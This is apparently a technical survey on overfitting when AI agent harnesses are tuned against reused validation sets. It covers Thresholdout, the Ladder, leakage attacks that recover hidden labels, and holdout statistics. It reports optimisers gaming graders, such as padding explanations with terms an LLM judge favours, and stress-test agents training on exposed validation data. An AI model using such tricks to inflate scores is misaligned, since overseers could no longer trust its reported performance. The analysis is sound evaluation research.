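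In this test, the usual comparison of training and holdout scores would not have revealed the overfitting, because the analyst had overfitted to both sets. When the analyst could access the holdout only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%. In another test, 20 of the attributes carried a weak real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier. The researchers used less noise than their proof requires, so these tests support the method in practice but do not confirm its formal guarantee.

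That guarantee needs far more cases than most agent benchmarks have. With a budget of 10 and a noise scale of 1 point, one of the explicit formulas from Dwork and colleagues gives 20,000 cases as enough to keep the hidden-set average within 10 points of the truth for any given query with 95% probability.

Thresholdout also works poorly on small sets because the public and hidden scores often differ by chance. If a harness with a true success rate of 50% runs on 50 public and 50 hidden cases, the two scores will differ by more than 4 points about two times in three. The procedure would use up its budget on differences unrelated to overfitting.

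### The Ladder: reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's alternative, the Ladder, needs no public set. The operator chooses a step size η. If a new candidate beats the best published score by more than η, the Ladder publishes the candidate's score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the optimiser can't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure.

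Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the best score can rise by η only about 1/η times. With a step of 10 points, there can be only around ten improvements, even if the optimiser submits thousands of candidates. The whole feedback history is then a short list of when each improvement came and what score it reached. The method limits overfitting because such a short history allows few possible harnesses.

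The operator has to balance two errors. A large step hides real progress, while a small one permits more improvements and so releases more information. With the best choice of η, the published score stays, with high probability, within a constant times

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

of the true success rate of the best candidate so far, where k is the number of submissions. The number of submissions matters little because it appears only inside the logarithm. The cube root is more costly, because the operator needs about a thousand times as many cases to make the error ten times smaller.

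Zheng estimated that a precision of 10 points requires about 1,000 cases and a precision of 1 point about a million. These estimates leave out constants and logarithms. Substituting 50 submissions into Zheng's theorem shows that a precision of 10 points with 95% probability requires more than 10,000 cases.

Hardt's later "Shaky Ladder" adds noise to the Ladder's comparisons and published scores, so its error shrinks approximately as n^(−0.4) instead of n^(−1/3). He also proved that no method can beat the n^(−1/3) rate if the scores it publishes stay very close to the actual scores on the hidden set. The limit for any method is √(log k / n), even if all candidates are fixed in advance.

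The Ladder resists the majority-vote attack because each record set by a random list makes the next one less likely, so the attacker receives only about log k useful replies from k submissions. In Blum and Hardt's simulation with 4,000 leaderboard labels, the attack biased scores only slightly on the Ladder but heavily on Kaggle's standard leaderboard.

They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. The Ladder changed only a few positions in the top ten, which suggests that it would have done competitors little harm. But the competition had shown little overfitting, so the replay could not test whether the Ladder prevents it.

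The replay and the simulation used a version that chooses the step automatically. It accepts a new submission if the gain exceeds one standard error of the difference between the new and old results. Zheng found that the attacker can exploit this rule by changing just two answers at a time. If both become correct, the new and old results are so similar that the standard error is tiny, and the rule accepts the submission. The attacker can repeat this for the whole list of answers. A fixed step would block the attack, because a gain of two answers is too small to register on a large set.

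### Replying with one bit

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduced the Ladder's reply to "improved" or "not improved", without a score. They designed this version for AI agents that build machine-learning models, but the mathematics also applies to a harness scored from 0 to 1 on a validation set.

The operator fixes two limits before the search: T, the maximum number of queries, and K, the maximum number of improvements. The search stops when it reaches either limit. To bound the error at the j-th improvement, one counts the possible histories up to that point. The first candidate always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat, so a history is determined by which of the other T − 1 queries produced the remaining j − 1 improvements. The number of histories is therefore at most

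N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Bertran and colleagues divide the 5% failure probability equally among the K possible improvements. The margin at the j-th improvement is then

ε_j = √(ln(2·N_j·K / 0.05) / 2n)

They used limits of 50 queries and 7 improvements. With 5,000 validation cases, the margin grows from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. The same formula gives these margins for smaller sets:

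| Improvement | Possible histories | Margin, 5,000 cases | Margin, 500 cases | Margin, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | ±2.4 points | ±7.5 points | ±24 points |
| Second | 49 | ±3.1 points | ±9.8 points | ±31 points |
| Fourth | 18,424 | ±3.9 points | ±12.4 points | ±39 points |
| Seventh | about 14 million | ±4.7 points | ±14.9 points | ±47 points |

With 50 cases, the guarantee is almost useless. If the seventh improvement scored 60%, its true success rate could be anywhere from 13% to 100%. Restricting the feedback further would not help much, because the margin of error is already 24 points at the first improvement, before the optimiser has learned anything. The operator would need about 1,100 cases to reduce the margin for the seventh improvement to 10 points.

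Bertran and colleagues also give a formula for pass-or-fail results that produces narrower intervals when the score is close to 0% or 100%. For a model with 94% accuracy on 5,000 cases, it shrinks the seventh interval from 4.7 points on each side to 2.5 below and 2.0 above. The interval is still wide when the set is small. If a harness passed 90% of 50 cases at the seventh improvement, the formula would show only that its true success rate was above about 46%.

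The guarantee holds only if the operator sets the limits before seeing the results. If a search stops after three improvements, the operator cannot set the limit to three afterwards and report a narrower margin. The guarantee also covers only the successive winners, so a rejected candidate may have been better than its score suggested without the optimiser detecting it.

The operator could also ask other yes-or-no questions, such as whether accuracy on the hidden set is at least 70%. Dwork and colleagues proposed a procedure called SparseValidate that can answer such questions. Its guarantee comes from the same kind of counting, because if nearly all the answers are the same, a short list of the exceptions is enough to describe the whole history.

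### Recovering single results from subset scores

An aggregate score hides individual results only if the optimiser cannot choose which cases it covers. Suppose a harness passes 30 of 50 cases, and the operator lets the optimiser request scores on subsets. The optimiser can leave out one case and request the score again. A score of 29 out of 49 means the harness passed the omitted case, and 30 out of 49 means it failed. Repeating this for each case reveals every result in about 50 queries.

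A minimum subset size does not prevent individual results from leaking. A minimum of 40 cases still allows scores on all 50 cases and on 49 of them, and the difference between those scores reveals the result for the omitted case. A better rule is to allow scores only for a few fixed groups that don't overlap. This still releases more information than one total. Five separate scores on groups of ten cases can reveal up to 17 bits, compared with 5.7 for a single score on all 50.

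The subtraction works cleanly only if the harness gets the same result on a case every time. If each case passes on half of its runs and the operator reruns every case for each query, the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of about 5 cases. That noise hides the effect of one missing case, and the optimiser would have to repeat both queries about 100 times to bring the standard error down to half a case. But operators often save results to avoid paying for new runs. If they calculate every subset score from the same saved results, subtraction again reveals the missing case's result, even for an agent that behaves randomly.

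Banning requests for subset scores does not fully prevent an optimiser from obtaining them, because a harness can create a subset itself. An optimiser could submit a copy of its harness that skips any task containing a certain word. If the total score drops from 30 to 29, exactly one of the solved tasks contains that word. Ordinary total scores can therefore reveal information about the hidden inputs as well as the results.

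Even a leaderboard that displays only exact ranks can leak individual answers. Zheng described an attack in which the attacker opens two accounts and submits nearly identical lists of labels from them, changing one label at a time. Whenever one account overtakes the other, the latest change was correct. The attacker can repeat this until every label is correct.

The counting bound still holds under all of these attacks, because it already allows for the worst use of every bit. But short feedback does not guarantee that each individual case stays secret. Dwork and colleagues point out that a short reply can still reveal something about one particular record, which differential privacy is designed to prevent.

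### What each restriction costs the optimiser

The simplest restriction is a cap on the number of queries. It limits every form of leakage, but also how many candidates the optimiser can compare. The cap has to cover everyone who shares results as a group. Zheng showed that a person with M accounts can weaken the Ladder's guarantee by a factor of about the cube root of M, and that using a new account for every submission turns the Ladder into an ordinary leaderboard. Several AI agents that search in parallel and exchange notes likewise count as one optimiser for the purposes of the bound.

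Rounding reduces the information in each score. On 50 cases, rounding to the nearest 10 points leaves 11 possible values, or about 3.5 bits. It also hides most small improvements, since a harness may need five more passes before its published score changes. An optimiser can get around this by finding a harness close to a rounding boundary. If 28 passes appear as 60% and 27 as 50%, a change in a single case can change the published score. Rounding very finely gives almost no protection. When Blum and Hardt studied Kaggle, it rounded scores to five decimal places, which was far too precise to stop the majority-vote attack.

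Noise hides single cases more reliably, but it makes real progress harder to see. Hardt's simulations suggest that the majority-vote attack becomes mostly ineffective when the noise is about three times the ordinary sampling error of the score. With 5,000 cases, this is a standard deviation of about 2 points, which an optimiser can tolerate. With 50 cases it is about 21 points, which is too much noise for choosing between two harnesses. The operator also has to limit repeated submissions, because an optimiser that submits the same harness 16 times and averages the replies cuts the standard deviation of the noise by three quarters.

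A one-bit reply creates a different problem, because a lucky candidate can block better ones. Suppose a harness with a true success rate of 50% passes 29 of 50 cases. A new harness with a true rate of 55% must pass at least 30 to count as an improvement. If its score is independent of the first one, it will fall short about 70% of the time, and the optimiser will probably discard a real gain of 5 points. When candidates share most of their code, the chance errors in their scores are partly correlated, which makes the comparison fairer, but the risk remains on small sets.

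Restricting feedback may reduce performance only slightly when the validation set is large. Bertran and colleagues used validation sets of at least 5,000 items and found that agents with one-bit feedback did about as well as agents that saw full scores. An optimiser that also has public cases can diagnose failures on those cases and use the validation set only to decide whether to keep a fix.

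## Why reused validation sets often remain informative, and when they do not

In theory, a held-out score has no guarantee of accuracy once the number of adaptive queries reaches the number of cases (Hardt and Recht, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, 2021). Yet researchers tuned image classifiers on the same few test sets for years, without Thresholdout or the Ladder, and the classifiers that did better on those sets generally did better on new images too. Whether agent developers can expect the same depends on why this happened.

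### New tests for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two heavily used image benchmarks. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small pictures, and 10,000 for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. They used the original image sources and labelling procedures, then ran a decade's worth of published models on the old and new sets.

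Every model was less accurate on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models' ranking barely changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new set for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

A model's drop in accuracy can be split into three parts:

old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

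The adaptivity gap is the part of the old score that comes from tuning on the old images. The distribution gap arises if the new images are harder. Sampling error was only about a point. Later models lost less on the new images than earlier ones did. If tuning had caused most of the drop, they should have lost more, because their designers had more old results to learn from.

Recht and colleagues also built three versions of the new ImageNet set, which differed in how often crowd workers had matched the images to their classes. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original set for one version, 3.2 points lower for another and 2.1 points higher for the third. All three contained new, correctly labelled images, so the choice of images alone could produce the drop or remove it.

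The slopes above 1 are weaker evidence than they look, because a model close to 100% accuracy has little room to improve on the old, easier set. On CIFAR-10, the best model made 77% fewer errors than an older network on the old images and 70% fewer on the new ones, so by that measure progress was slightly smaller on the new set. The stable ranking is better evidence, but rankings would also be stable if tuning had inflated every score by the same amount. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't rule this out.

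Kaggle competitions allow a more direct comparison because a public leaderboard scores submissions on one held-out set throughout a competition, and a separate test set, used only once, decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two rankings across 112 competitions and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting", even though participants had a strong incentive to climb the public leaderboard.

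### Why the damage was mild

One explanation is that the competing models are similar. Hardt and Recht define similarity by how often a worse model gets a case right that a better one gets wrong. If this is rare, the choice of cases affects the models' scores in much the same way, as it does for edited copies of one harness. Suppose two models are equally good but disagree on a share d of the cases, with one passing and the other failing. On n cases, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √(d/n). With 50 cases, this is 10 percentage points if they disagree on half of them and 4.5 points if they disagree on a tenth.

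*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) found that image classifiers are highly similar and that this similarity keeps a test set useful for longer. Similar models can still improve on one another, since two models that are 85% similar can differ by up to 15 points in accuracy.

Validation sets are also harder to overfit when each question has many possible answers. A random guess is right half the time with two classes but only once in a thousand on ImageNet, so the majority-vote attack has fewer correct guesses to combine. Bertran and colleagues credit Feldman, Frostig and Hardt with working out how extra classes reduce overfitting. Software repair tasks benefit in the same way because they also have many possible answers.

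Researchers also adapt to validation scores less aggressively than the theory allows. They adjust familiar designs instead of submitting random answers, and they tend to publish only clear improvements. Recht and colleagues point out that publishing only clear improvements roughly implements the Ladder, though unintentionally.

Bertran and colleagues, building on work by Arora and Zhang, favour the explanation that reused validation sets often remain informative because successful strategies have short descriptions. A researcher may see hundreds of scores, but the winning strategy can often be described by a known architecture, a training method and a few settings. The number of strategies with such short descriptions is limited, which limits how closely any of them can match the quirks of one test set.

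These explanations are compatible, and the image studies can't separate them. Hardt and Recht doubt that similarity and publishing habits account for everything.

### Compressing a search into 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues tested the idea of short descriptions on Claude Opus agents that build machine-learning models. Their eight datasets covered census records, synthetic gene data, film reviews, two image-classification tasks, image generation, language modelling and human-preference prediction.

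For up to several hundred rounds, an agent called the explorer edited a training script, trained a model and received the model's validation score. Whenever the score was a new best, a second agent summarized the strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent, the reproducer, then built a model from that summary and the training data, without seeing the explorer's code or querying the validation set. If the explorer's score had come from quirks of the validation cases, the reproducer should have scored lower than the explorer.

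The reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The count was the same when it was allowed 64 tokens. In one language-modelling search, the explorer had made about 30 non-default choices, yet 16 tokens were enough to preserve the result, though performance fell sharply at 8.

The 5% criterion is easy to meet on some datasets. When the reproducers received a blank message, they averaged 91.1% accuracy on the film reviews and 79.2% on the census data. The one-bit searches, which performed about as well as the searches with full scores, reached 94.3% and 81.9%. A blank message would therefore probably have passed on both datasets, which account for 8 of the 41 checkpoints. The gene data are a stronger test, because accuracy there was 62% with blank messages and 75% with the one-bit search. All four gene checkpoints passed.

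Nor are 32 tokens short enough to give a strong guarantee. For a message of up to B tokens from a vocabulary of V, the margin is

ε = √(((B + 1)·ln V + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 cases, the formula gives about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues call it loose because it counts every string of tokens, including nonsense. It also covers only the reproducer's model, so the close match with the explorer is evidence about the explorer's strategy, not proof.

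In a separate experiment, Bertran and colleagues replaced the explorer's scores with one-bit replies and ran each condition three times. On all eight datasets, the agents with one-bit feedback matched or slightly outperformed those with full scores on the holdout. On the five classification tasks, validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points. They suggest that the agents were mostly choosing between strategies with large differences in effect, so they had little need for exact scores.

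### A stress test with exposed validation data

If short messages preserve only real improvements, overfitted results should fail to reproduce. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave the explorer the validation examples and told it that its only goal was to maximise validation accuracy. For several tasks they also shrank the validation set, to as few as 200 images for CIFAR-10, or added wrong labels that rewarded memorisation.

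The agents trained on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. The researchers then gave fresh agents messages of up to 128 tokens, and counted a failure if the original agent's validation result was more than 5% better than the fresh agent's. This test flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and 6 of the other 64.

The detection rate is good, but the exploitation was easy to detect because it depended on training on validation examples that the reproducer did not have. The exposed examples had also become public cases. The stress test therefore shows that failed reproduction exposes blatant exploitation. It doesn't show whether the method would catch an inflation of 2 or 3 points from picking the luckiest of many candidates, which is the more likely problem when the optimiser sees only total scores.

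A short description also doesn't rule out every shortcut. The LiveMath trick described earlier, where one option gives away the right answer, fits easily into 32 tokens. A fresh agent could apply it to new questions written in the same way and score higher without being any better at mathematics. Reproduction can expose a strategy that depends on particular cases, but not one that relies on a quirk shared by the whole distribution.

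### What the model may have seen before

Limits on feedback, such as allowing only a one-bit reply or a 32-token message, don't help if the language model has memorized the validation cases, or discussions of them, from its pretraining data.

Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that such memories drove their results. The explorers improved over many rounds instead of starting with their best model, and reproduction failed when the message became too short. Bertran and colleagues also banned pretrained image models on ImageNet. These are reasonable arguments against the models having remembered a complete solution, but partial knowledge could still help. A model that can turn "12 layers, Muon optimiser" into a working program has learned from years of published recipes, many of which researchers tuned on the same benchmarks.

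The small gap between validation and holdout scores does little to show that the models had not seen the data in pretraining. For most of the datasets, Bertran and colleagues made the two sets by randomly splitting a standard evaluation set, so a model that had seen the whole set would have scored higher on both. The gene data are the best evidence against this concern, because the researchers generated them artificially. For the other tasks, they recommend new data collected after the model's training cutoff.

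Agent developers face the same problem when their hidden cases come from public sources. If the model's training data included the fix for a bug, a harness that prompts the model to reproduce known fixes will score well on validation, no matter how little feedback the operator releases.

### From thousands of cases to tens

The validation sets in the main experiments held between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, or 5 million tokens of text for language modelling. Agent suites often have fewer than a hundred cases. If two equally good candidates disagree on a tenth of the cases, chance alone produces a score difference with a standard deviation of 0.4 points on 5,000 cases, but 7 points on 20. An "improved" result is therefore reliable for a 2-point gain on 5,000 cases, but close to chance on 20.

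Agents also add prediction noise, which a trained classifier normally lacks, so even two identical copies of a harness will disagree on some cases.

It is also unclear whether good harnesses have short descriptions. Some of the useful repairs in earlier sections do, such as warning the agent when an edit has changed nothing. But optimisers produced a 103-line prompt and a 503-line harness, and much of that text concerned particular tasks or objects. Bertran and colleagues tested training recipes, so their result of 38 out of 41 is little evidence of how often a harness could be compressed successfully. A developer could run the same test by giving a fresh agent the seed's code and a one-line summary of the winning harness.

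### Do selection scores predict gains for tool-using agents?

*Beyond Prompts* (Zhao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a study of automatic harness search by Airbnb researchers, provides evidence from agents. The researchers divided each benchmark into "repair" cases for finding faults, "gate" cases for accepting and choosing candidates, and "scorecard" cases, which they ran once at the end. The gate cases serve as a validation set and the scorecard cases as a private holdout.

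The experiments used BFCL, which tests sequences of function calls, and two customer-service simulations from τ²-bench, Retail and Telecom. BFCL had 100 gate cases and 600 scorecard cases, while each simulation had 20 gate cases and 74 scorecard cases. In the simulations, the agent passed a scorecard case only if it succeeded in all four runs. Each optimiser had up to 16 searches per benchmark. GPT-5.4-mini was the agent, and Claude Opus 4.7 proposed the edits.

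On BFCL, every search by all eight optimiser variants produced a harness that beat the seed on the scorecard. The simulations gave much less consistent results. The table shows gains over the seed in percentage points:

| Benchmark and optimiser | Average gain | Best search | Searches with a gain | Gain after choosing by gate score, unlucky case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, hill climbing | +3.2 | +23.0 | 58% | −1.2 |
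| Telecom, hill climbing | +0.3 | +20.3 | 25% | −8.1 |
| Retail, GEPA (prompt only) | −4.7 | +1.4 | 25% | −9.5 |
| Telecom, GEPA (prompt only) | 0.0 | +10.8 | 50% | −7.1 |
| Retail, PRISM | +14.9 | +21.6 | 100% | +10.1 |
| Telecom, PRISM | +10.1 | +13.5 | 100% | +7.8 |

The hill climber kept an edit only if it raised the gate score. On Telecom, three quarters of its searches still ended with no gain on the scorecard, so a higher score on 20 gate cases was a poor predictor of even whether the scorecard score would rise.

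The last column simulates a developer who runs several searches and keeps the harness with the best gate score. Zhao and colleagues drew searches at random up to a fixed budget, picked the one with the highest gate score and recorded its scorecard gain. They repeated this 5,000 times and reported the 5th percentile of the gains.

GEPA's results are the most telling because its searches were so cheap, at $2 each on Retail and $6 on Telecom. The most expensive optimiser cost $112 and $138 per search, so a budget that covers one of its searches pays for more than twenty of GEPA's. With at most 16 distinct searches to draw from, the chosen harness then almost always has one of the three highest gate scores. If those scores were informative, it should usually beat an average GEPA harness. In the unlucky case, however, it was 4.8 points worse than GEPA's average on Retail and 7.1 points worse on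 Telecom. With so few distinct searches, this could be bad luck, but there is no sign that choosing by gate score found better harnesses.

The contrast with BFCL fits the argument about size and noise. BFCL had five times as many gate cases. The researchers also ran its agent at temperature 0, which makes a language model's output less random, while the simulations used the default temperature and a simulated customer. BFCL also involves a different kind of task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate's size.

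PRISM, the researchers' own optimiser, used the small gate in every generation and still made real gains in every search. When it used the gate only for the final decision, its average gain fell from 14.9 to 12.9 points on Retail and from 14.2 to 10.7 on BFCL, although the confidence intervals overlap.

Limits on what PRISM could edit mattered more. It could change the prompt, but its code edits had to follow three patterns, such as correcting a malformed tool call or blocking a call until the agent had done a required check. Without that restriction, the average gain dropped to 4.7 points on Retail and 6.5 on BFCL. The restriction may have reduced overfitting by narrowing the range of candidates, but the permitted edits may simply have been better.

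Zhao and colleagues do not report the correlation between gate scores and scorecard gains, which would answer the question more directly. They list a best "gate" score for each of the six models that proposed edits, but on BFCL each of these scores equals the model's best scorecard gain plus 51.1, which is almost exactly the seed's scorecard result. The column therefore probably contains mislabeled scorecard results, so its close agreement with the gains is not evidence that gate scores track them.

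### Choosing a candidate and reporting its score

A validation set is fit for choosing between candidates if it is large enough to detect the differences that matter. For a true gain g to be about two standard deviations above zero, the set needs roughly

n ≈ 4d / g²

cases, where d is again the share on which the two harnesses disagree. If they disagree on 10% of cases, a 10-point gain takes about 40 cases, a 5-point gain 160 and a 2-point gain 1,000. If randomness in the agent raises the disagreement to 30%, the numbers triple. They apply to a single comparison, so a search with many candidates needs more.

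A smaller validation set can still be useful, because a developer who picks the worse of two harnesses that differ by one point loses only that point. Mistakes do more damage when most edits are harmful, as in Hu and Tang's experiments, because a harmful edit that scores well by chance may replace a better seed. Keeping the seed among the candidates and requiring an edit to beat it by a clear margin reduces that risk.

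However, selection bias can make the chosen harness's validation score too high. In the earlier example of 100 equally good harnesses, choosing the top scorer did no harm, but reporting its score would have overstated its success rate by 18 points. The developer can keep the top scorer, but before reporting a result, needs to run it on cases that weren't used to choose it.

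## The private holdout: what one untouched evaluation establishes

A private holdout and a validation set can look the same, since in both the cases are hidden and the developer sees only a total score. They differ in how the developer uses that score. Once it can influence a later choice, such as which harness to keep or whether to search for longer, the set has become a validation set, even if the paper still calls it a holdout.

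### When a holdout becomes a validation set

A set was a holdout if the developer would still have chosen the same harness and reported the result with a different score.

Some developers plot the holdout score after every round but let only the public score decide which edits to keep. If nobody would have reacted to the curve, whatever its shape, the last score is as trustworthy as one from an unopened set. In practice, a falling curve is a good reason to stop, and stopping for that reason uses the holdout to choose a harness. If that is the only choice the curve affects, the margin of error grows modestly. Suppose the public scores alone determine five successive harnesses, and the developer uses the curve to pick one of them. The margin of error then has to hold for all five at once, which on 100 cases widens it from about 10 points either way to about 13. If the developer also changes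 the edits in response to the curve, the number of possible harnesses grows quickly, as with any validation set.

A team may run the holdout once but publish only if the result is good. The score played no part in choosing the harness, so it is a fair estimate for the team, but readers see a biased selection of scores. Suppose many teams each test an edit that neither helps nor hurts on average, using 100 cases, and the pass or fail result differs between the edited harness and its seed on 20 of them. The measured gain then has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so roughly one team in eight sees a gain of 5 points or more. If only those teams publish, the average published gain is about 7 points. Teams can prevent this bias by committing, before they run the holdout, to publish whatever the result is. If a team resumes the search after a bad result and then runs the same cases again,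 those cases have become a validation set.

When many teams use the same holdout once each, every score is a fair estimate for its own harness, but the top score tends to overstate the winner's true success rate. If 20 teams submit equally good harnesses with a true success rate of 50%, the winner will score about 59% on 100 cases. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (2023) makes this point about public challenges, where the winning score reflects both ability and luck, so the organisers don't know which team is best. A margin of error that holds for all 20 scores at once is about 15 points, compared with 10 for a single score. The same correction applies when one team compares many pairs of harnesses. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that adjusts for every comparison in the set, including those a user might prefer to leave out. If teams learn from each other's scores and enter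 again, they are reusing the holdout adaptively as a group.

### From a higher score to a better agent

Suppose a developer runs the seed and the new harness on the holdout, and the new one scores higher. The conclusion that it is better at this kind of task rests on five premises:

1. The holdout cases are independent draws.
2. They come from the distribution that the claim is about.
3. The holdout score had no influence on the harness or on the decision to report it.
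4. A pass from the grader means that the agent did the task.
5. There are enough cases that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

If the cases are not independent, the score is still right on average, but the usual margin of error is too narrow. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and questions about the same passage tend to be hard or easy together. When Miller (2024) allowed for this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the standard error was three times the usual figure. Bugs from one software project can have the same effect. If an agent always fixed either all of a project's bugs or none of them, the project would count as a single observation.

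A holdout score estimates performance only on the distribution its cases come from. Randomly splitting one pool of cases gives the holdout the same distribution as the public cases, but the pool may not match the work the agent will do later. Cases from an old benchmark may also have leaked into the model's training data, unlike the user's next task.

Using the holdout to choose a harness, or to decide whether to publish, brings back selection bias.

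If a faulty grader also scores the holdout, a gain from exploiting its faults can appear there in full. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimiser that filled an agent's explanations with terms that the grading model scored highly. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. The same grader would probably have given those terms high scores on new cases too.

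If the holdout has too few cases, a higher score may be luck even when the evaluation is otherwise sound. A small holdout can also easily miss a real gain.

Even when all five premises hold, the conclusion applies only to one frozen harness, run with one model and one computing budget. The evaluation does not show that the optimiser would find an equally good harness on another run, or why the score rose. An improvement from making more model calls would therefore still count.

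### How many cases are enough

For a single harness, the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured success rate. With 100 independent cases, each run once, and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 points, so the interval extends about 10 points on either side. A harness that scores 50% could well have a true success rate of 41% or 59%.

A paired comparison of the seed and the new harness depends only on the cases that one passes and the other fails. Suppose there are 125 such cases, or 20% of 625. A gain of 5 points means the new harness passes about 78 of these and the seed about 47, a difference of 31. If the harnesses were equally good, the difference would vary around zero with a standard deviation of √125, or about 11. The gain is therefore about 2.8 standard deviations from zero.

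That distance gives the test 80% power, meaning that it would detect a true gain of this size four times out of five. A result has to be 1.96 standard deviations from zero to pass the usual 5% significance test. The other 0.84 allows for bad luck, so that the measured gain falls below the bar only one time in five. For a disagreement share d and a true gain g, the number of cases is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / g²

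With d = 20% and g = 5 points, this gives about 625 cases. The earlier rule, 4d/g², gives a smaller number, but a true 5-point gain would then be only two standard deviations above zero, and a significance test would miss it about half the time. Without pairing, the developer would need almost 1,600 cases for each harness.

| Holdout cases | 95% margin for one harness at 50% | Smallest gain detected with 80% power, if the harnesses disagree on 20% |
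|---|---|---|
| 19 | ±22 points | Out of reach |
| 34 | ±17 points | Out of reach |
| 100 | ±10 points | About 12 points |
| 450 | ±5 points | About 6 points |
| 625 | ±4 points | About 5 points |
| 2,500 | ±2 points | About 2.5 points |

"Out of reach" means that even the largest possible gain would not give 80% power. The largest possible gain is the share of cases on which the harnesses disagree.

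Repeated runs also let a comparison detect smaller differences, but only down to a limit. In one of Miller's worked examples, which has 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5, but no amount of repetition would bring it below about 6.6. Extra runs don't count as extra cases, so an analysis that treats 34 tasks with two runs each as 68 independent results will usually report too narrow a margin of error.

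Lowering the model's temperature is not a safe way to reduce the noise. Miller points out that it can change the model's average score. It can also turn a question the model answers correctly 60% of the time into one it always gets right, which makes the model's accuracy vary more between questions.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If so, a published margin of error of 5 points should be between about 8 and 12 points.

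Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark. That is a reasonable target for short questions, but few agent benchmarks have nearly that many cases because each one can take many minutes and model calls. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, the evaluations cost about $9,000, while all the harness searches together cost about $2,000.

### What 34 unseen tasks can rule out

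A small holdout can settle little. For example, Wang and colleagues found an average change of 0.0 on 34 unseen tasks out of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.1 in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They used a search method called AHE, in which one agent reads summaries of earlier runs and edits the harness. They switched off the part of AHE that looks for existing harnesses tuned to the benchmark, since these could have carried knowledge of the test tasks into the result.

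On the 34 test tasks, the success rate changed by +1.2 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.0 for GPT-5.4 and −1.4 for GPT-5.4 mini. Each task ran twice, so one run out of 68 changes the rate by about 1.5 points, and the two non-zero changes amount to roughly one run each. A run also counts as a failure if the test machine crashes or the connection to the model times out, so a single technical fault could produce a change of that size.

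If the seed and the evolved harness disagree on 20% of tasks in a single run, the 95% margin for one model ranges from 11 points, if all the disagreement is random variation between runs, to 15 points, if it reflects lasting differences between the harnesses. Averaging over the three models narrows the margin to between 6 and 9 points, provided their errors are independent. The result is therefore good evidence against an average gain of 10 points or more, but a gain of 5 points remains plausible.

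Wang and colleagues conclude that current methods "appear prone to severe overfitting", but their holdout result is too imprecise to support "severe". The gain on the search tasks averaged only 2.1 points in the earlier experiment, so there was little apparent improvement to lose.

Another weakness is that the evolved harness for the final test was chosen using only 10 validation tasks. One task changes the validation score by 10 points, so the choice was probably close to random, and a better candidate may have been passed over. The final test measured the whole procedure, including that choice.

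A holdout alone can't show whether a search beats simpler methods, but the study also compared them directly. Five rounds of harness evolution without access to the graders' tests gave an average success rate of 67.4% on all 89 tasks, compared with 68.2% for the seed. Making five attempts with the seed and letting the model choose the best gave 72.3%. So even a real gain on unseen tasks might not justify a search if spending the same computation on extra attempts would achieve more.

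Adapting a harness to one case can still be worthwhile if the goal is to solve that case. Wang and colleagues let agents rewrite their memory, tools and instructions while playing the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, in which a player has to discover the rules. Claude Opus 4.8's average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5. The researchers would need a holdout only to claim that the rewritten harnesses would help in games beyond these 25.

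### HarnessCompass: 50 search tasks and 450 held out

*Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger holdout, separated from the search tasks by a random split of SWE-bench Verified. Its optimiser must reject edits that name a particular task, test file or private function, and keep only rules that could apply to an unfamiliar project.

With GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from 54% to 66% on the search tasks and from 51.6% to 60.4% on the 450 held-out tasks, a held-out gain of 8.8 points. If the two harnesses have different outcomes on 20 to 30% of the held-out tasks, the 95% margin of error on that gain is 4 to 5 points. An unpaired comparison would give a margin of about 6.5 points, still smaller than the gain, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance in which tasks were chosen.

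The holdout provides weaker evidence for other results in the paper. AHE, which Zhang and colleagues ran for comparison, gained 3.1 points on the same tasks, and their finished harness gained 3.4 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both gains are smaller than the margin of about 4 points at 20% disagreement.

The two studies also conflict less than their conclusions suggest. AHE gained 3.1 points on 450 SWE-bench tasks and 0.0 on 34 Terminal-Bench tasks, and the difference between those gains is well within the combined error. The set-ups also differed. Zhang and colleagues turned off the model's extended reasoning, which may have left more room for a better harness to help, and ran AHE for 20 rounds instead of five.

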